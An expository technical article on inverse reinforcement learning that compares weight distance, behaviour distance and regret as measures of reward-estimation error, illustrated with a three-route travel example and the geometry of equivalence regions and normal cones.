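# Distance between reward functions and distance between their optimal behaviours in inverse reinforcement learning

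## Rewards, optimal behaviour and three ways to compare two reward functions

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives every course of behaviour a number, and searches for the behaviour with the highest number. Inverse reinforcement learning is a group of machine learning methods that infer what a person values by starting with the person's behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers need these methods because they often cannot write the reward function down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs speed against following distance, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, without being able to say how much each of these counts. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently,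 but neither believed they could specify a reward function for driving well.

Once a machine has estimated a person's reward function, it acts to maximise that estimate. The estimate is almost never exact, so it matters how one measures the error. One can compare the numbers in the person's and the machine's reward functions, compare the optimal behaviour under each, or work out how much the person loses when the machine follows its own estimate. These measures do not, in general, rise and fall together. Two reward functions can have nearly the same numbers but lead to very different behaviour, or have very different numbers but lead to the same behaviour.

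### Task instances, features and weights

A task instance is one planning problem with a specific start, goal, surroundings and set of possible actions. For example, carrying plates from the table to the sink is a different task instance in each kitchen. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions that a machine goes through in a task instance.

When the outcome of an action depends partly on chance, an agent cannot fix its trajectory in advance. Instead, it chooses a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Researchers usually state such problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state after each action, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

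The reward depends on features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its length or how near it passes to people. Each feature has a weight that says how much it counts. With φ(τ) for the list of features and w for the list of weights, the reward is the weighted sum

R(τ, w) = w · φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + wₙφₙ(τ),

and the optimal behaviour is the trajectory that makes this sum largest:

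τ*(w) = arg max over τ of w · φ(τ).

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) treats a robot's motion planner as this function from weights to paths. The planner returns the person's favourite path when given the person's weights, but an estimate of those weights may produce the same path or a different one.

For policies the arithmetic is the same, except that one averages over chance. Abbeel and Ng define the feature expectations of a policy as the features it collects on average, with later ones discounted:

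μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). The policy's occupancy measure describes it in more detail, giving how often the policy visits each state-action pair, again with later visits discounted. Summing the features weighted by the occupancy measure gives μ(π). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward function on states and actions. If they share only their feature expectations, they have the same value for every choice of w, but not necessarily under other reward functions.

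A designer usually chooses the features. If the features leave out something a person cares about, no choice of w gives the right reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that the extra loss from their method in that case is at most proportional to the largest omitted piece of reward.

Suppose a traveller can take any of three routes to the same destination. Each route takes some time and carries some risk. The traveller gives time a weight w, between 0 and 1, and risk a weight 1 − w, so the single number w describes the traveller's preferences.

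| Route | Time | Risk | Total cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w | w is below 0.375 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | w is between 0.375 and 0.667 |
| Fast | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w | w is above 0.667 |

Negating the features turns costs into rewards, so φ(Safe) = (−9, −1) and the route with the lowest cost has the highest reward. Each entry in the last column is an equivalence region, a set of weights for which the same behaviour is optimal.

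### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are a great many, which is the central difficulty of the field. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that picks the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This function can be found efficiently with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. They gave two algorithms for the case where the whole policy is known and another for the more realistic case where only some trajectories have been observed.

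If a traveller takes the Middle route, we can conclude only that w lies between 0.375 and 0.667. Ng and Russell's rule picks w = 0.5, where Middle costs 4 and the other two routes cost 5 each. This is a reasonable guess, but the traveller's choice fits 0.39 or 0.65 equally well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to act well without settling the matter. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. Next it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It solves the task for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the collection and goes round again. It stops when no weight vector of length 1 or less gives the expert a margin above some small number ε. A random mixture of the collected policies,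 call it π̃, then has feature expectations within ε of those of the expert's policy πᴇ, and for every w of length 1 or less

|w · μ(π̃) − w · μ(πᴇ)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ(πᴇ)‖ ≤ ε.

The true weights, whatever they are, are among those covered, so the machine earns almost as much as the expert under the expert's own reward function. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover that function. By 2004, then, a method already existed that guaranteed how well the machine would perform without guaranteeing that it would find the true weights.

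### Learning the weights from answers

Demonstrating a task can be hard, such as when a robot arm has many joints to control. It is easier to answer a preference query, in which a person sees two trajectories, A and B, and chooses the better one. If people answered without error, a preference for A would mean that w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0. Each answer would then divide the space of weights in two and rule out one side. For example, a traveller who prefers Safe to Fast must have 1 + 8w ≤ 8 − 6w, which gives w ≤ 0.5. This rules out Fast as the best route, but either Safe or Middle could still be the best.

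People do err, most of all when the options are close. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, start from a probability distribution over w and update it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · P(w).

The term P(answer | w) requires a model of how people answer, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model. In it, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward:

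P(A is chosen over B | w) = exp(β w·φ(A)) / [exp(β w·φ(A)) + exp(β w·φ(B))].

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the answers are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. For a traveller with w = 0.36, the cost is 3.88 for Safe, 4 for Middle and 5.84 for Fast. If β = 1, this traveller picks Safe over Fast 88% of the time, but Safe over Middle only 53% of the time, because those two costs differ by just 0.12. With β = 10, the 53% rises to 77%. Since β and w enter the formula only as a product, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Researchers commonly fix β, or the length of w, to avoid this problem.

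Bıyık and colleagues point to support for this formula from neuroscience and psychology, and Pitis (2026) derives it from axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. The main axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the relative odds of two options to depend only on the difference in their value, regardless of what other options are available. Combined with the requirement that better options get higher probability, this implies the exponential form whenever there are at least three options. Pitis intends the axioms as advice on how to design an agent, so the derivation is not evidence that people behave this way. It also does little to justify the formula for preference queries alone, because with two options any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom.

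With more options, the axiom fails when some of them are near copies of each other, a known weakness that Pitis discusses. The same traveller, choosing among all three routes with β = 1, takes Safe 49% of the time. If we add a second Middle route that differs only in the colour of its signposts, the model's figure for Safe falls to 34%, though no sensible traveller would react that way to the extra route.

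The Boltzmann model is the default model of how people answer, but there are others. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) base their learning algorithm on the assumption that a person gives the right answer with one fixed probability above a half, however similar the two paths are. The Boltzmann model is also the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of outputs. There too, β is normally one fixed number for all answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes altering β so that comparisons that probably reflect a cognitive bias carry less weight in the fit.

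### Weight distance, behaviour distance and regret

Suppose now that w is the person's true weight vector and w′ is the machine's estimate. A weight distance compares the two vectors directly. The most common choice in robotics is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between them:

α(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

The alignment of two weight vectors w and w′ equals 1 when they point the same way. The alternative is the mean squared error, which averages (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)² over the n weights. Doubling every weight changes the squared error but not the alignment or the optimal route.

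A behaviour distance compares what the two weight vectors lead to. For single trajectories one can take the Euclidean distance between the features of the two optimal ones,

d(w, w′) = ‖φ(τ*(w)) − φ(τ*(w′))‖,

and for policies the distance between feature expectations or between occupancy measures. Counting the states in which two policies choose different actions is a cruder version.

Regret is the reward that the person loses, by the person's own reward function, when the machine optimises w′. In absolute terms it is

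Regret(w, w′) = w · φ(τ*(w)) − w · φ(τ*(w′)).

Relative regret is 1 minus the ratio of the reward obtained to the best reward obtainable. If rewards are negative, as they are for the three routes, one inverts the ratio. If they can be positive or negative, one has to normalise them first.

Two pairs of travellers show how much these measures can disagree. The weights on time are 0.36 and 0.39 in the first pair and 0.39 and 0.65 in the second.

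| Measure | 0.36 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal routes | Safe and Middle | Middle and Middle |
| Euclidean distance between weight vectors | 0.042 | 0.37 |
| Mean squared error of the weights | 0.0009 | 0.068 |
| Alignment | 0.998 | 0.874 |
| Behaviour distance (features) | 5.83 | 0 |
| Absolute regret | 0.12 | 0 |
| Relative regret | 0.03 | 0 |

The first pair is much closer by any weight distance. Its squared error is about 75 times smaller, and the angle between its vectors is about 3 degrees, compared with 29 for the second pair. Yet only the first pair has different optimal routes. The weights 0.36 and 0.39 lie on either side of the boundary at 0.375, so the optimal route changes from (9, 1) to (4, 4), a distance of √34 = 5.83. The weights 0.39 and 0.65 are nearly at opposite ends of the same region, so a machine that mistook one for the other would still take the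 optimal route on this journey.

The first pair also shows that behaviour distance differs from regret. The routes are very different, but the loss is only 0.12 on a cost of about 4, because near the boundary the traveller is almost indifferent between the two routes. With weights of 0.374 and 0.376, the features would still be 5.83 apart, but the regret would fall to 0.008. Abbeel and Ng's inequality is consistent with this but very loose here, since it allows a loss of up to 4.28 for a traveller with w = 0.36. Similar features guarantee a small loss, but dissimilar features do not necessarily mean a large one, because the traveller may gain in time almost exactly what they lose in risk.

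Regret comes closest to what the person cares about. Wilde, Kulić and Smith argue that people judge a robot by what it does and have no interest in the weights inside its motion planner. They add that the reason for asking people questions is that people find these weights hard to state. Regret also has the advantage that, unlike the other two measures, it doesn't depend on the units used. Halving the unit of time doubles every measured time, so the weight on time must halve to keep the rewards the same. This changes the angle between the weight vectors and increases the distance between Safe and Middle from 5.83 to 10.44, but the regret is still 0.12.

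Regret, however, is not symmetric, so we must specify which weights are the true ones. If the traveller's true weight is w = 0.36 and the machine's estimate is 0.7, the traveller ends up on Fast and loses 1.96. If the two values are swapped, the traveller ends up on Safe and loses 2.80. Relative regret also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If road works add ten units of time to all three routes, the traveller with w = 0.36 still loses 0.12 by taking Middle, but the relative regret drops from 3% to 1.6%.

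More seriously, regret is specific to one task instance. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, illustrate this with a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed along smooth curves. The features are path length and jerk, which stands for discomfort or risk. The user weights both at 0.5, and the two estimates of these weights are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). By symmetry, the estimates have the same alignment, 0.98, and the same squared error, 0.01. On one journey, however, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. Alignment does not reflect this difference because it is calculated without the planner. When Wilde and Alonso-Mora moved the goal, the first estimate had a regret of 0.17 and the second had none. Someone who chose the estimate with the lower regret on the first journey would therefore have chosen the worse one for the second.

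Behaviour distance, like regret, depends on the task instance, since a route is optimal only for a particular map. The best argument for also considering weight distance is that a weight vector stays the same across instances. If the estimated weights are exactly right, the resulting behaviour is optimal in every instance with the same features, but any error in the weights removes this guarantee.

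### Predicting answers and ranking trajectories

All three comparisons need the person's true weights. An experimenter chooses these weights in a simulation but cannot observe them in a real person. Studies with real users therefore often use predictive measures, which test an estimate on answers that were not used for learning. Accuracy is the share of those answers that the estimate predicts correctly. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the estimate gave to the answers people chose, so a wrong prediction made with high probability lowers the score more than one made with probability near one half. If the traveller with w = 0.36 says that Safe is better than Middle, an estimate of 0.39 with β = 1 gives that answer a probability of 0.47 and scores −0.75, while the true weight gives it 0.53 and scores −0.63.

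Wilde and Alonso-Mora call such measures indirect and point out that they depend on which questions are in the test set. The example of the three routes supports both points. The traveller with w = 0.36 ranks the routes Safe, Middle, Fast, the one with 0.39 ranks them Middle, Safe, Fast, and the one with 0.65 ranks them Middle, Fast, Safe. If the travellers answer all three possible questions without error, the accuracy is 67% both for the pair 0.36 and 0.39 and for the pair 0.39 and 0.65, because each pair agrees on two questions out of three. But the first pair disagrees about the best route, so regret is positive, while the second disagrees only about the worst route, so regret is zero. If the test leaves out the question about Safe and Middle, the estimate of 0.39 for the traveller with 0.36 gets a perfect score.

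Some researchers still prefer to compare whole rankings. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates a learned reward function by how well its ranking of a large and varied set of trajectories agrees with the true one. Regret could not be computed in the environments studied there, because training any policy is resource-intensive and finding an optimal one is infeasible. The work also aims to produce accurate reward functions rather than to train policies, so a mistake at the bottom of the ranking matters, though it matters less to someone who wants to know what the machine will do.

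### Reward loss and policy loss

The distinction between errors in the reward and errors in behaviour goes back at least to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that people use inverse reinforcement learning for two different jobs. One is reward learning, where the reward function is itself the object of interest, as when a poker program models an opponent's attitude to money and taste for certain hands. The other is apprenticeship learning, where one observes an expert in order to decide how to act oneself. Each job has its own loss. With R for the true rewards, one number per state, and R̂ for the estimate, the loss in reward learning is

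‖R − R̂‖₁ (linear) or ‖R − R̂‖₂ (which they call squared error),

and the loss in apprenticeship learning is

‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ,

where V*(R) lists the best value attainable from each state and V^π(R) the value that the machine's policy π attains. The first is a weight distance in which every state is a feature. The second is regret, computed from every possible starting state and combined into one number by a norm p of one's choice.

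Ramachandran and Amir put a probability distribution over reward functions and updated it on the expert's actions, using a Boltzmann model in which the probability of an action depends on its long-run value rather than its reward. For reward learning, the standard estimates from this distribution are the mean, which minimises the expected squared error, and the median, which minimises the expected linear error. For apprenticeship learning, they proved that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value equals its value under the mean reward function, and the same policy maximises both.

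The theorem can lead the machine to choose a route that is certain not to be the traveller's favourite. Suppose the machine considers w = 0.2 and w = 0.7 equally likely. The first kind of traveller wants Safe and the second wants Fast, but the mean is 0.45, so the machine should choose Middle. This is still the right choice because its expected regret is 0.8, compared with 1.4 for Safe and 2.1 for Fast. The same mean therefore minimises the expected reward loss, provided that loss is squared, and identifies the route with the lowest expected regret, but the two losses remain different quantities. Ramachandran and Amir plotted them separately, and their method improved on Ng and Russell's by both measures on randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states.

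Current theory treats accuracy in the reward function and accuracy in behaviour separately. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the quality of imitation by how far the learner's distribution over trajectories is from the expert's, and treats error in the reward parameters as an additional question. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that one kind of accuracy can be attainable when the other is not. In their setting, an observer must keep guessing the reward function of a person who is still learning what to do. They make only a weak assumption about how the person improves, which is that the average reward lost per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero.

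In the simplest version, a single choice repeated many times, the observer can keep regret low with a crude strategy. At each step, the observer guesses that the action the person took last has the maximum reward and that all others have none. Acting on these guesses leads to a total regret at most one unit higher than the person's own regret while learning. But the guesses are poor estimates of the reward function, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that for any method of guessing there is some learner of this kind for whom the total error in the rewards grows in proportion to time. Watching such a learner can therefore reveal the best action without revealing the values of the others. An observer who watches a traveller settle on Middle can repeat the journey, but if Middle is closed, the observer can't tell whether Safe or Fast is better, because that depends on whether w is below or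 above 0.5.

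## Why optimal behaviour stays the same and then jumps

On the map with three routes, the weight on time can vary widely without changing the best route, but even a tiny change that crosses 0.375 or 0.667 makes a different route best. The same pattern holds, for geometric reasons, in every task instance with finitely many trajectories and a reward of the form w · φ.

### Trajectories as points and weights as directions

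Each trajectory corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its features. With time on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis, the three routes lie at (−9, −1), (−4, −4) and (−2, −8). The weights (w₁, w₂) give a direction in the same plane, and the reward w · φ measures how far a point lies in that direction. If a line perpendicular to w slides in the direction of w, the last point it touches is the optimal trajectory.

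That point lies on the edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For the three routes, the hull is a triangle. Only a corner can be the unique optimum. Every other point in the hull is a weighted average of corners, so its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards and cannot exceed the highest of them.

A corner φᵢ is optimal when it does at least as well as every other point φⱼ, that is, when

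(φᵢ − φⱼ) · w ≥ 0 for every j.

Each of these inequalities confines w to one side of a hyperplane through the origin (a line with two features, a plane with three). Together they confine w to a cone with flat sides, called the normal cone of the hull at φᵢ. *PolyStepOR* (2026), a work on learning to make decisions without examples of optimal ones, proves that the same description holds for any finite set of options with linear costs.

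This cone is the equivalence region of the trajectory. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, study such regions for robots that weigh breaking traffic rules against travel time. They fix the weight on time at 1, so their regions are slices through the cones. These cones are convex, so if two estimates of a person's weights lead to the same route, every estimate on the line between them does too.

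For the three routes the cones are as follows, with angles measured from the time axis.

| Route | Optimal when | Directions of w | Angle of the cone | Part with no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5w₁ ≤ 3w₂ and w₁ ≤ w₂ | 59° to 225° | 166° | 31° |
| Middle | 5w₁ ≥ 3w₂ and w₁ ≤ 2w₂ | 27° to 59° | 32° | 32° |
| Fast | w₁ ≥ 2w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₂ | −135° to 27° | 162° | 27° |

Two of the boundaries are the familiar thresholds. Weights of 0.375 on time and 0.625 on risk point at 59°, and weights of 0.667 and 0.333 point at 27°. Each cone's angle is 180° minus the triangle's angle at that corner. Middle's corner is 148°, so its cone is only 32° wide.

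Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, call the boundary between two cones a wall and the difference φᵢ − φⱼ a jump vector. The jump vector is perpendicular to the wall, and its length depends only on the two trajectories, so crossing the wall between Safe and Middle changes the features by a distance of 5.83, however small the step. Two cones share a wall only if an edge of the hull joins their corners. The edge joining Safe and Fast is on the far side of the triangle, so their wall is at 225°, where a traveller would want to lose time and run risks. Safe and Fast also tie at w = 0.5, but Middle beats both there, so the tie doesn't affect behaviour.

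The same inequalities tell us how large an error in the weights must be before it can matter. If trajectory i is optimal for w, the distance from w to the nearest wall is

r = min over j of (φᵢ − φⱼ) · w / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖,

the lead in reward over a rival divided by the distance between their features. A traveller with w = 0.5 is 0.17 from the nearest wall, and one with w = 0.36 is only 0.021 from it. Any change to the weight vector shorter than r leaves the route as it was. *PolyStepOR* uses a radius of this kind to work out which search steps are too small to change any decision.

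### A route that is never optimal

Suppose the map has a fourth route, Valley, with a time of 6 and a risk of 3. No other route beats it on both time and risk, since Safe is slower and the other two are riskier. No weights make Valley the best route, though, because its cost of 3 + 3w is higher than Safe's when w is below 0.4 and higher than Middle's when w is above 0.333. Valley comes closest at w = 0.375, where it costs 0.125 more than the best route. In the drawing, Valley lies just inside the edge from Safe to Middle, since that edge has a risk of 2.8 at a time of 6. If Valley's risk were 2.7, it would lie outside the edge and be optimal for w between 0.362 and 0.394.

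*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on a chat interface for problems with several objectives, calls outcomes like Valley unsupported. No other outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on one, but no weighted sum selects them. A person can still have good reason to want such an outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, even if every weighted sum favours one of the other sites. The owner's preferences are then not linear in the features, so there is no true w to find.

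If a traveller takes Valley, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour and linear preferences can only infer w = 0, which makes every route equally good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each demonstrator loses at most a known amount ε compared with the best behaviour. This widens each cone, and they keep the reward functions that lie in the widened cones of all demonstrators. With ε = 0.2, a traveller who takes Valley must have w between 0.36 and 0.40, while one who takes Middle could have any w from 0.35 to 0.70. Under this assumption, the imperfect choice narrows down the weights more than the optimal one does, but the conclusion is wrong if the traveller, like the mine owner, has preferences that no weighted sum describes.

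### The same picture for policies

By randomising between routes, a traveller can achieve average times and risks that no single route offers. Taking Safe on 40% of journeys and Middle on the other 60% gives an average time of 6 and an average risk of 2.8, which is better than Valley if only averages matter. In general, a policy corresponds to an average of this kind, and it is natural to plot the policy's occupancy measure.

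Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

Here μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state and P the probability of moving from one state to another. The equation balances visits to s′ against starts there and arrivals from elsewhere. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains that these linear conditions make the set of attainable occupancy measures a convex polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in many dimensions. A policy's total reward is proportional to r · d, where r lists the reward of each state-action pair, so finding the best policy means solving a linear program over this polytope.

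The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The occupancy measures that are optimal for a given reward function form a face of the polytope, which is a single corner if the best behaviour is unique and an edge or a larger face if there are ties. A reward function that gives every state-action pair the same reward makes the whole polytope optimal, and Kim and colleagues add steps to their method to avoid such uninformative answers. Each face has a normal cone, the set of reward functions for which it is optimal. Together these cones form the normal fan, which covers the whole space of reward functions.

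*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) applies the normal fan to problems in which the reward changes from one round to the next. Hidajat proves that rewards can move any distance without changing the optimal policy. For example, a film recommender can keep recommending documentaries at no loss while a user's tastes change greatly, as long as documentaries remain the best choice. But if the user is nearly indifferent between documentaries and romantic comedies, a slight change can make the old policy wrong. The loss from crossing a wall depends on when the wrong choice takes effect, because an early choice redirects all later visits. In a problem with ten steps and the same loss at every affected step, an error from the first step onwards causes ten times the loss of an error at the last step.

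*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a normal cone has two parts. The first is potential shaping, which changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount and so cannot affect which is best. The second comes from active constraints, which are limits the policy has reached. In an ordinary decision problem, the only limits are that visits cannot be negative, and a policy reaches such a limit for every action it never takes. Lowering the reward of an unused action by any amount therefore leaves the policy optimal. A policy that visits every state and takes every action has reached no limits, so its cone contains only potential shaping, and it is optimal only if all policies are equally good.

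The designer's choice of features limits which behaviours can be optimal. A policy's feature expectations are a linear function of its occupancy measure, so the attainable feature expectations form a projection of the polytope, and a corner of the polytope can fall inside that projection. For example, if choosing a route is a single decision with four options, the occupancy measures form a tetrahedron with one corner for each route. A reward function that gives 1 for Valley and 0 for the other routes makes Valley optimal. But describing the routes only by time and risk projects the tetrahedron onto a triangle with corners at Safe, Middle and Fast. Valley lies inside this triangle, so no reward function that is a weighted sum of the two features can make it the only optimal route.

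### The optimal value has kinks but no jumps

Although the best route jumps, the reward it earns does not. The optimal value is

V*(w) = max over τ of w · φ(τ),

and for the three routes, with weights w and 1 − w,

V*(w) = max(−1 − 8w, −4, −8 + 6w).

Plotted against the weights, each trajectory's value is a straight line, or a flat sheet if there are more features, and V* is the highest of these values at each point. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* calls this the upper surface. It is continuous because every line is continuous and the lines meet where the optimal route changes. It is also convex. Each trajectory's value halfway between two weight vectors is the average of its values at those two vectors, so it can't exceed the average of the two optimal values. For example, the optimal values at w = 0.2 and w = 0.7 are −2.6 and −3.8, which average −3.2, and the optimal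 value at the midpoint, w = 0.45, is −4.

The slope of V* is −8 as long as Safe is optimal, 0 for Middle and 6 for Fast. With any number of features, the gradient of V* at w is the feature vector φ(τ*(w)) wherever the optimum is unique. Optimal behaviour is therefore the slope of the optimal value, and a jump in behaviour is a kink in the value. Convexity also puts the jumps in order. The optimum for w is at least as good under w as the optimum for w′, and the reverse holds under w′. Adding the two inequalities gives

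(w − w′) · (φ(τ*(w)) − φ(τ*(w′))) ≥ 0.

Increasing the weight on time alone can thus never lead to a slower route.

V* describes a machine whose weights change together with the person's, so it differs from what a person gets from a machine that has the wrong weights. If the person's weights stay at w = 0.36 and only the estimate changes, the person's cost is 3.88 for estimates below 0.375, 4 from there to 0.667, and 5.84 above that. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out this asymmetry: the reward obtained is linear in the true weights for a fixed estimate, but piecewise constant in the estimate for fixed true weights. The jump at 0.375 is small because this traveller's own weights are close to that boundary. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues use the same fact to show that, when cost vectors are spread smoothly over many cases, the average loss from a small error is proportional to the square of the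 error.

### Continuous problems

Real robots can usually vary their paths continuously instead of choosing among only three routes. Whether the plateaus and jumps then disappear depends on the shape of the set of attainable features.

Suppose that two features can take any values inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The furthest point in the direction w is then

φ* = w / ‖w‖.

On the disc, the optimal features point the same way as the weights, so the angle θ between two weight vectors determines the distance between their optimal features, which is 2 sin(θ/2). For travellers with w = 0.36 and w = 0.39, the angle is 3° and the distance is 0.056. For travellers with w = 0.39 and w = 0.65, the angle is 29° and the distance is 0.50. The second pair therefore behaves much less alike than the first, the reverse of what happened with the three routes.

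Now stretch the disc into an ellipse that extends a distance a along the first axis and b along the second. The optimum becomes

φ* = (a²w₁, b²w₂) / √(a²w₁² + b²w₂²).

Behaviour still changes smoothly as the weights turn, but no longer evenly. With a = 10 and b = 1, turning the weights 3° away from the short axis moves the optimum by 4.64, while turning them 3° away from the long axis moves it by only 0.005. The same angle between weights can therefore change behaviour almost 900 times as much in one place as in another. A change of units is enough to cause this, because measuring one feature in units a tenth as large turns the disc into this ellipse.

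Half a disc illustrates all the possibilities. It contains the points of the original disc whose first feature is zero or negative, so it has a round side on the left, a flat side on the right, and corners at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

- If w points to the left, the optimum moves smoothly around the arc.
- If w points up and to the right, the optimum stays at (0, 1) for a full 90° of directions. If w points down and to the right, it stays at (0, −1) for another 90°.
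- If w points directly to the right, every point on the flat side is equally good, and a slight turn of w moves the optimum from one corner to the other, a distance of 2.

As the reward changes, optimal behaviour can stay at a corner of the feasible set, jump across a flat side, or move gradually along a curved side. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) similarly distinguishes polyhedra, where the optimal decision is generally discontinuous when several decisions tie, from a class of uniformly rounded sets, where one can bound how far the optimal decision moves.

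*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) gives a short argument for why roundness helps. Suppose the reward falls away from the optimum quickly enough that any alternative at distance D loses at least (m/2)D², for some positive number m. Take the optima for w and w′, a distance D apart. Under w, the optimum for w′ loses at least (m/2)D². Under w′, it is at least as good as the optimum for w. Subtracting one comparison from the other shows that (w − w′) · (φ − φ′) is at least (m/2)D². The same product is at most ‖w − w′‖ · D, so

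D ≤ (2/m) ‖w − w′‖.

The argument fails for the three routes because Safe and Middle tie at w = 0.375 despite being 5.83 apart, so no positive m works. A planner can create roundness artificially. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues add a small penalty for squared distance from a reference point, which spreads each jump over a narrow band of weights around the wall. Choosing at random among good options smooths behaviour similarly.

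In robot planning, corners and flat sides often come from obstacles. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that has to go around one. For a range of weights, the best plan is the tightest feasible path around one side. The planner switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough. The obstacle creates a corner because it stops the path from getting any tighter. It also rules out everything between the two sides, which leaves a gap that the convex hull bridges with a flat edge. In simulations with a vehicle that drives along smooth curves, Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted the reward of five users against the estimated weight. The plots had jumps and looked very different once the goal had moved.

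Wilde and colleagues, in their paper on maximum regret, measured the effect in a simulated driving task with continuous states and actions and one other vehicle on the road. They drew 3,000 weight vectors uniformly at random and computed two errors for each: the weight error, (1 − α)/2, where α is the alignment with the user's weights, and the path error, a form of relative regret. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors clustered at a few values, almost as if the car had only a few paths to choose from. This shows that behaviour may not change gradually with the weights even when actions are continuous. It does not prove that the car had only a few distinct best paths, because two different paths can have the same cost, and the result covers only one driving task.

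### How many regions there are

With two features, running the planner a few times is enough to find all the equivalence regions. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, the Eisner–Severance method. For the routes, it first plans for w = 0 and w = 1, which gives Safe and Fast. These two tie at w = 0.5 with a cost of 5, so the method plans again at 0.5 and finds Middle, which has a cost of 4. It then checks where Safe ties with Middle, at 0.375, and where Middle ties with Fast, at 0.667. The planner finds no route with a lower cost at either point, so both are true boundaries. Finding these three regions takes five runs, and in general B regions take between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 runs. With three features the regions become polygons, and most algorithms trace their edges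 by similar searches along lines.

B can be enormous. For some problems, such as finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, the number of regions stays manageable. But for shortest paths on a graph with n points, Nemesch and colleagues report that it can grow like n raised to a multiple of log n, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. This is true even if only one number varies, as w does here, and even if the graph can be drawn on a flat map without any roads crossing.

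In the appendix to their paper on equivalence regions, Wilde and colleagues prove that the general problem of counting the regions is at least as hard as counting all paths between two points of a graph. The proof gives every edge its own weight, a penalty added to the edge's travel time. For any path P, they set the weights on its edges to zero and the weight on every other edge to the total travel time of all the edges in the graph. Any other path must use at least one edge outside P, and the penalty and travel time for that edge alone add up to more than the total for P. So P is optimal for these weights. Since P can be any path, every path has an equivalence region, and a method for counting the regions would also count the paths.

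Counting paths is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions. A fast algorithm for it would imply P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The proof requires as many weights as there are edges, so it does not by itself rule out listing the regions for a robot with four features. The growth that Nemesch and colleagues report for shortest paths is a more relevant concern when the number of weights is small and fixed.

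In practice, researchers estimate the set of regions by sampling. Wilde and colleagues did so for an industrial site with 26 to 52 user-defined rules and a graph of 5,185 points. They drew weights, planned a path for each and collected the distinct paths. The regions differed drastically in volume, and sampling easily misses the small ones. If Valley had a risk of 2.7, its region would take up 3.2% of the range of w. A sample of 100 random draws would miss that region about 4% of the time and a region a tenth as wide 72% of the time.

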